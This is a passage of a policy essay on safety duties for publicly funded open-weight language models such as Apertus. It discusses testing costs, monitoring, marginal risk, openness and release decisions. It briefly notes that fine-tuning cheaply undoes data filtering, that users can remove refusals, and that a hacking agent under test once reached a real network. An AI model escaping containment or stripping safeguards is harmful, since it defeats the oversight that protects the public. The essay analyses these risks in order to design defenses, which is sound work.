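A public builder can afford a basic test of what fine-tuning would unlock. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that reversing the effect of EleutherAI's data filter on a 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost less than $100 in computing. The same amount of training on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about ten times as much computation, which suggests a computing cost of under $1,000, far less than the cost of the researchers' time.

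Other tests are much harder to pay for. OpenAI's deeper assessments may include laboratory studies and red-teaming by experts. These studies can show whether a person gets further with a model's help, whereas a multiple-choice test like WMDP only tests the model on relevant facts. In 2025, the Apertus team had people question the model about weapons by hand, but it concentrated on household weapons.

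Testing agents also requires containment. An agent that tries to break into a practice network may reach a real one, as the Hugging Face incident showed. OpenAI responded by isolating workloads and testing security continuously, and promised to give its outside testers guidance and security measures. Apertus 1.5 can use software tools, so testing its hacking ability would need some of the same precautions, though a weaker model is less likely to escape.

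Monitoring would be a continuing expense. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new system at about 20% of compute. A public host could start with a simpler system, such as Ai2's guard model WildGuard. WildGuard has 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the larger Apertus model, so having it read every prompt and answer once would add very roughly 10% to the compute needed to run that Apertus model.

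Some of the companies' internal checks depend on having a large staff. Anthropic promises to share its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom can raise concerns. A university project may not have that many people. At almost no cost, it could still give one named person the power to stop a release and have someone outside the project review the decision.

#### Classified knowledge and public institutes

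OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, because the law restricts the information. A consortium with members in many countries could hardly get clearance for everyone. A government laboratory could test the model instead and report only whether it gave worrying answers. The builder could then neither check the result nor publish the questions, which is awkward for a project that promises full openness.

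Public safety institutes are the obvious source of help with such tests. EleutherAI, a nonprofit public builder, trained the *Deep Ignorance* models and tested them with the UK AI Security Institute. This shows that an institute and a nonprofit can share the work, although these were research models with harmless stand-in knowledge, not a chatbot being checked before public release.

Smaller partnerships are possible too. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* page links to news that an EPFL laboratory and UNICC, the United Nations computing center, developed a framework that others can adapt to test the safety and reliability of AI systems.

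An institute with few staff has good reason to test the most capable models first, so public builders' models will usually be among the last tested. A public model should be tested sooner if screening suggests it may be close to a threshold, because a mistake can't be undone once the weights are published.

### How far behind public models are

Open-weight models from companies generally trail the best closed models, and public models generally trail both. As a rough indication of the gap, any model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations was trained with at least 13 times as much computation as the larger Apertus 1.5 model.

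This gap in resources doesn't necessarily produce an equal gap in ability, because better data and methods can partly make up for less computation. But Ibrahim also reports that weaknesses on key tasks still limit Apertus's competitiveness after its first year.

Public builders fall further behind partly because they accept limits that others may not. The Apertus team honored opt-outs and license terms, and the GPT-NL team gave up most of the text it could legally have used. Public builders also work on languages that add little to English test scores. Some are not trying to catch up. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, said it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

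Distance from the frontier can be a misleading measure of safety, because the frontier advances every year while a threshold such as "helps a novice make a known biological weapon" stays fixed. OpenAI's models began to show advanced biology abilities in 2025, according to Help Net Security. A public builder that stayed two years behind would reach the same point in 2027, and one that stayed three years behind would reach it in 2028. Either could then need the safeguards that OpenAI needed in 2025.

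This is more pressing because EPFL promises regular updates with steadily expanding capabilities, and Public AI expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years".

### One standard for every builder

The argument for a single standard is that a victim is harmed just as badly whether the attacker used a company's model or a university's. Google DeepMind argues similarly that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless every developer whose models reach critical abilities applies them, and that its security recommendations will work only if the whole frontier field follows them.

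The argument for holding public builders to frontier safety standards is strongest when they publish their models' weights. Suppose five companies spend heavily on filters that stop people from getting help with a pathogen, and a university then publishes a model that gives the same help. Attackers would use the university's model, so the companies' filters would provide little protection.

But Google's claim concerns models that have reached critical abilities. If every safeguard applied to every model, nobody could publish weights, because published weights can't be monitored or withdrawn. A canton that uses Apertus to translate documents on its own computers would lose the model, and the public would be no better protected from severe harm if Apertus couldn't have contributed to such harm.

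The companies don't follow a single standard either. Their frameworks cover different risks and define thresholds differently, and Anthropic has declined to bind itself to industry-wide recommendations that its rivals ignore. It would be odd to hold a university to those recommendations before holding the companies to them. Still, this position sensibly holds that the same ability should trigger the same concern wherever it appears, and that every builder should have to check for it.

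### Duties that rise with capability and added risk

Anthropic wants regulators to try to spare smaller developers unnecessary paperwork when deciding who must provide a risk analysis. All three companies also let a developer consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what other available models already make possible.

The result depends on what the developer compares the model with. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with the tools available in 2021, 14% with the best open model available today, and 15% with a new public model:

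- increase over the 2021 tools = 15% − 10% = 5 percentage points
- increase over today's best open model = 15% − 14% = 1 percentage point

OpenAI's baseline for its biological threshold is the tools available in 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. Both companies consider today's models only later, when deciding which safeguards a dangerous model needs. This order matters because small increases in risk add up. If four more builders each add one percentage point, the attacker's chance reaches 19%, nearly double the 2021 figure, even though each builder could truthfully call its own contribution small.

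The marginal argument is still good for most current public models. If the new model gave the attacker only a 12% chance, he would use the better open model instead, and the release would not improve his chances. This also limits what a public builder can achieve by restricting its own model. Removing virology knowledge from Apertus protects few people if anyone can download a stronger model with that knowledge for free.

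A builder can't justify publishing weights by pointing to an equally capable closed model behind an API, because filters and account checks make that model less useful to an attacker than its abilities suggest. Any comparison with existing models also has to cover the builder's own specialty. Apertus may be unremarkable in English and still be the best available tool for writing propaganda in a language that other models handle badly, a risk its developers tested for.

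OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards on these grounds only if it finds that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, admits publicly that it is doing so, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A public builder could meet the first two conditions. The third is hard to meet when both models are open, because users can remove refusals from either. Filtering the pretraining data is one of the few lasting ways to make the public model safer.

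When marginal risk plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report. It also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own share is limited. Public builders could adopt both rules, with a university board or a funder in place of the trust. Of the five positions, this one gives the most workable rule for deciding what a builder must do, if someone outside the development team reviews the comparison.

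### Openness as a contribution to safety

EPFL and Public AI present openness as a reason to trust Apertus. Public AI calls the model "fully inspectable", and EPFL argues that openness supports accountability and helps organizations comply with their own rules.

A fully open builder can do better than the frontier companies on outside scrutiny. Outsiders could trace some of Olmo's unsafe answers to data that Ai2 had published, whereas readers of a company's safety report usually have to trust its account of the tests. Anthropic notes that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for reviewing its risk reports.

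But permission to audit a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Auditors need skill, money and a reason to look, and most public models attract less attention than Olmo. An audit after release also comes too late to protect people who use the first version, and researchers have had mixed success in repairing the faults they trace. The builder could get more from outsiders by giving a few of them the finished model a month or two before release.

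Openness also can't make up for a dangerous ability. If a model could help a novice build a weapon, publishing its training data would let researchers learn why, but publishing its weights would let attackers use the model. The value of openness is therefore a weak reason to publish a model above the thresholds, though it is a good reason to publish models below them.

### Higher duties for public money

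Some people expect more of taxpayer-funded builders. The British MP Sarah Edwards came close to this view when she asked why models for the public sector need to train on everything. In the Netherlands, TNO has acted on a similar idea by sharing revenue with the owners of GPT-NL's training data, though the law didn't require it to.

The value of an extra safety duty depends on what it requires. Requiring public builders to run every expensive test a frontier company runs would make taxpayers pay for laboratory studies of models that a cheap screening could have cleared. Requiring much stronger refusals would benefit ordinary users of hosted versions, but anyone who wanted an unrestricted model could download a company's weights instead.

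A duty to disclose makes more sense. Taxpayers have a fair claim to know what their model was tested for and how it did, including when the results are bad. The Apertus team met this standard when it published HarmBench results worse than those of most other fully open models. It has been slower to publish the scores for version 1.5. Publishing existing scores and naming the person who approved the release both take very little effort.

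There is also some evidence that when one developer publishes a safety framework, others follow. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023. According to GovAI, eleven companies later adopted similar ones, and laws in California, New York and the EU built on them. These frameworks mostly assume that the developer controls access to its model, and no public builder is among METR's twelve. If a university wrote thresholds and release rules for open weights, other public builders could copy them without needing a company's resources.

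### Shared testing and hosting

Public AI already runs Apertus for the public on a shared hosting service and has invited other public institutions to join. CSCS offers a similar service to Swiss academics. Several builders could also jointly pay for one guard model, one team to handle abuse reports and one set of logs.

Testing is even easier to share, because most of the cost is in writing the test. EleutherAI's partners put the cost of making the WMDP datasets and tests at over $200,000. If ten builders split the cost of another set at that price, each would pay over $20,000. A shared set would also let readers compare models directly.

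Pooling has two weaknesses. If every builder uses the same tests, they may all miss the same danger, and they may gradually tune their models to the test questions. The group could reduce this weakness by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly. The testers would also depend on the builders for their income. Anthropic wants to avoid outside reviewers whose revenue depends entirely on companies like itself, and the same caution applies here. Government funding for the testers, for example through a safety institute, would help.

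Shared hosting protects people who use the official service, who may well include most people without technical skills. It does not affect downloaded copies, so someone planning a serious attack could avoid its safeguards by running the model at home. Shared hosting is therefore worthwhile for reducing everyday harms such as harassment or bad medical advice, but shared testing is more directly relevant to severe harms.

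### If a public project reaches the frontier

Large public projects, such as OpenEuroLLM or IFM's work in Abu Dhabi, might not stay behind the frontier. If such a project produced one of the most capable models in the world, it could no longer argue that releasing the weights adds little marginal risk. No comparable weights would be available to download, so the release itself would set the new baseline.

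The project would need to protect the weights from early in training. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans a release. This would be a difficult change for a consortium that trains on an academic supercomputer and shares files among many institutions, since each institution is another place from which the weights could be stolen. Some members would probably lose access to the weights they had helped make.

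Fully open builders would also have to change when they publish checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. A late checkpoint of a frontier model may be nearly as capable as the final model, so a builder that posted checkpoints during training would in effect release the model before testing it. Builders would have to test each checkpoint before posting it or hold them all until training ends.

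After the tests, the project would have several choices besides publishing everything or nothing. It could release a version trained on filtered data and keep the version trained on the full data on its own servers for vetted researchers. It could license the weights to identified organizations, as GPT-NL does, although one careless or dishonest licensee could leak them. Or it could host the model and delay releasing the weights until defenses improve, for example until software companies have fixed the flaws the model can find.

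Waiting may be easier for a public builder than for a company. Anthropic promises to delay only when it has a significant lead, because it fears falling behind competitors. A university has no investors to satisfy. But a government that paid for independence from foreign companies may press for a release on time, and the researchers may have told their funders that the model would be open. The builder would be in a stronger position if the grant agreement stated from the start which test results would stop publication and who decides.

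Publishing the data and code while withholding the weights would be a partial compromise. An individual could not afford to repeat a frontier training run, but a large company or a hostile state could, and having the complete data and code would save it time. The project would therefore have to assess the risks of releasing the data and code, as well as the risks of releasing the weights.
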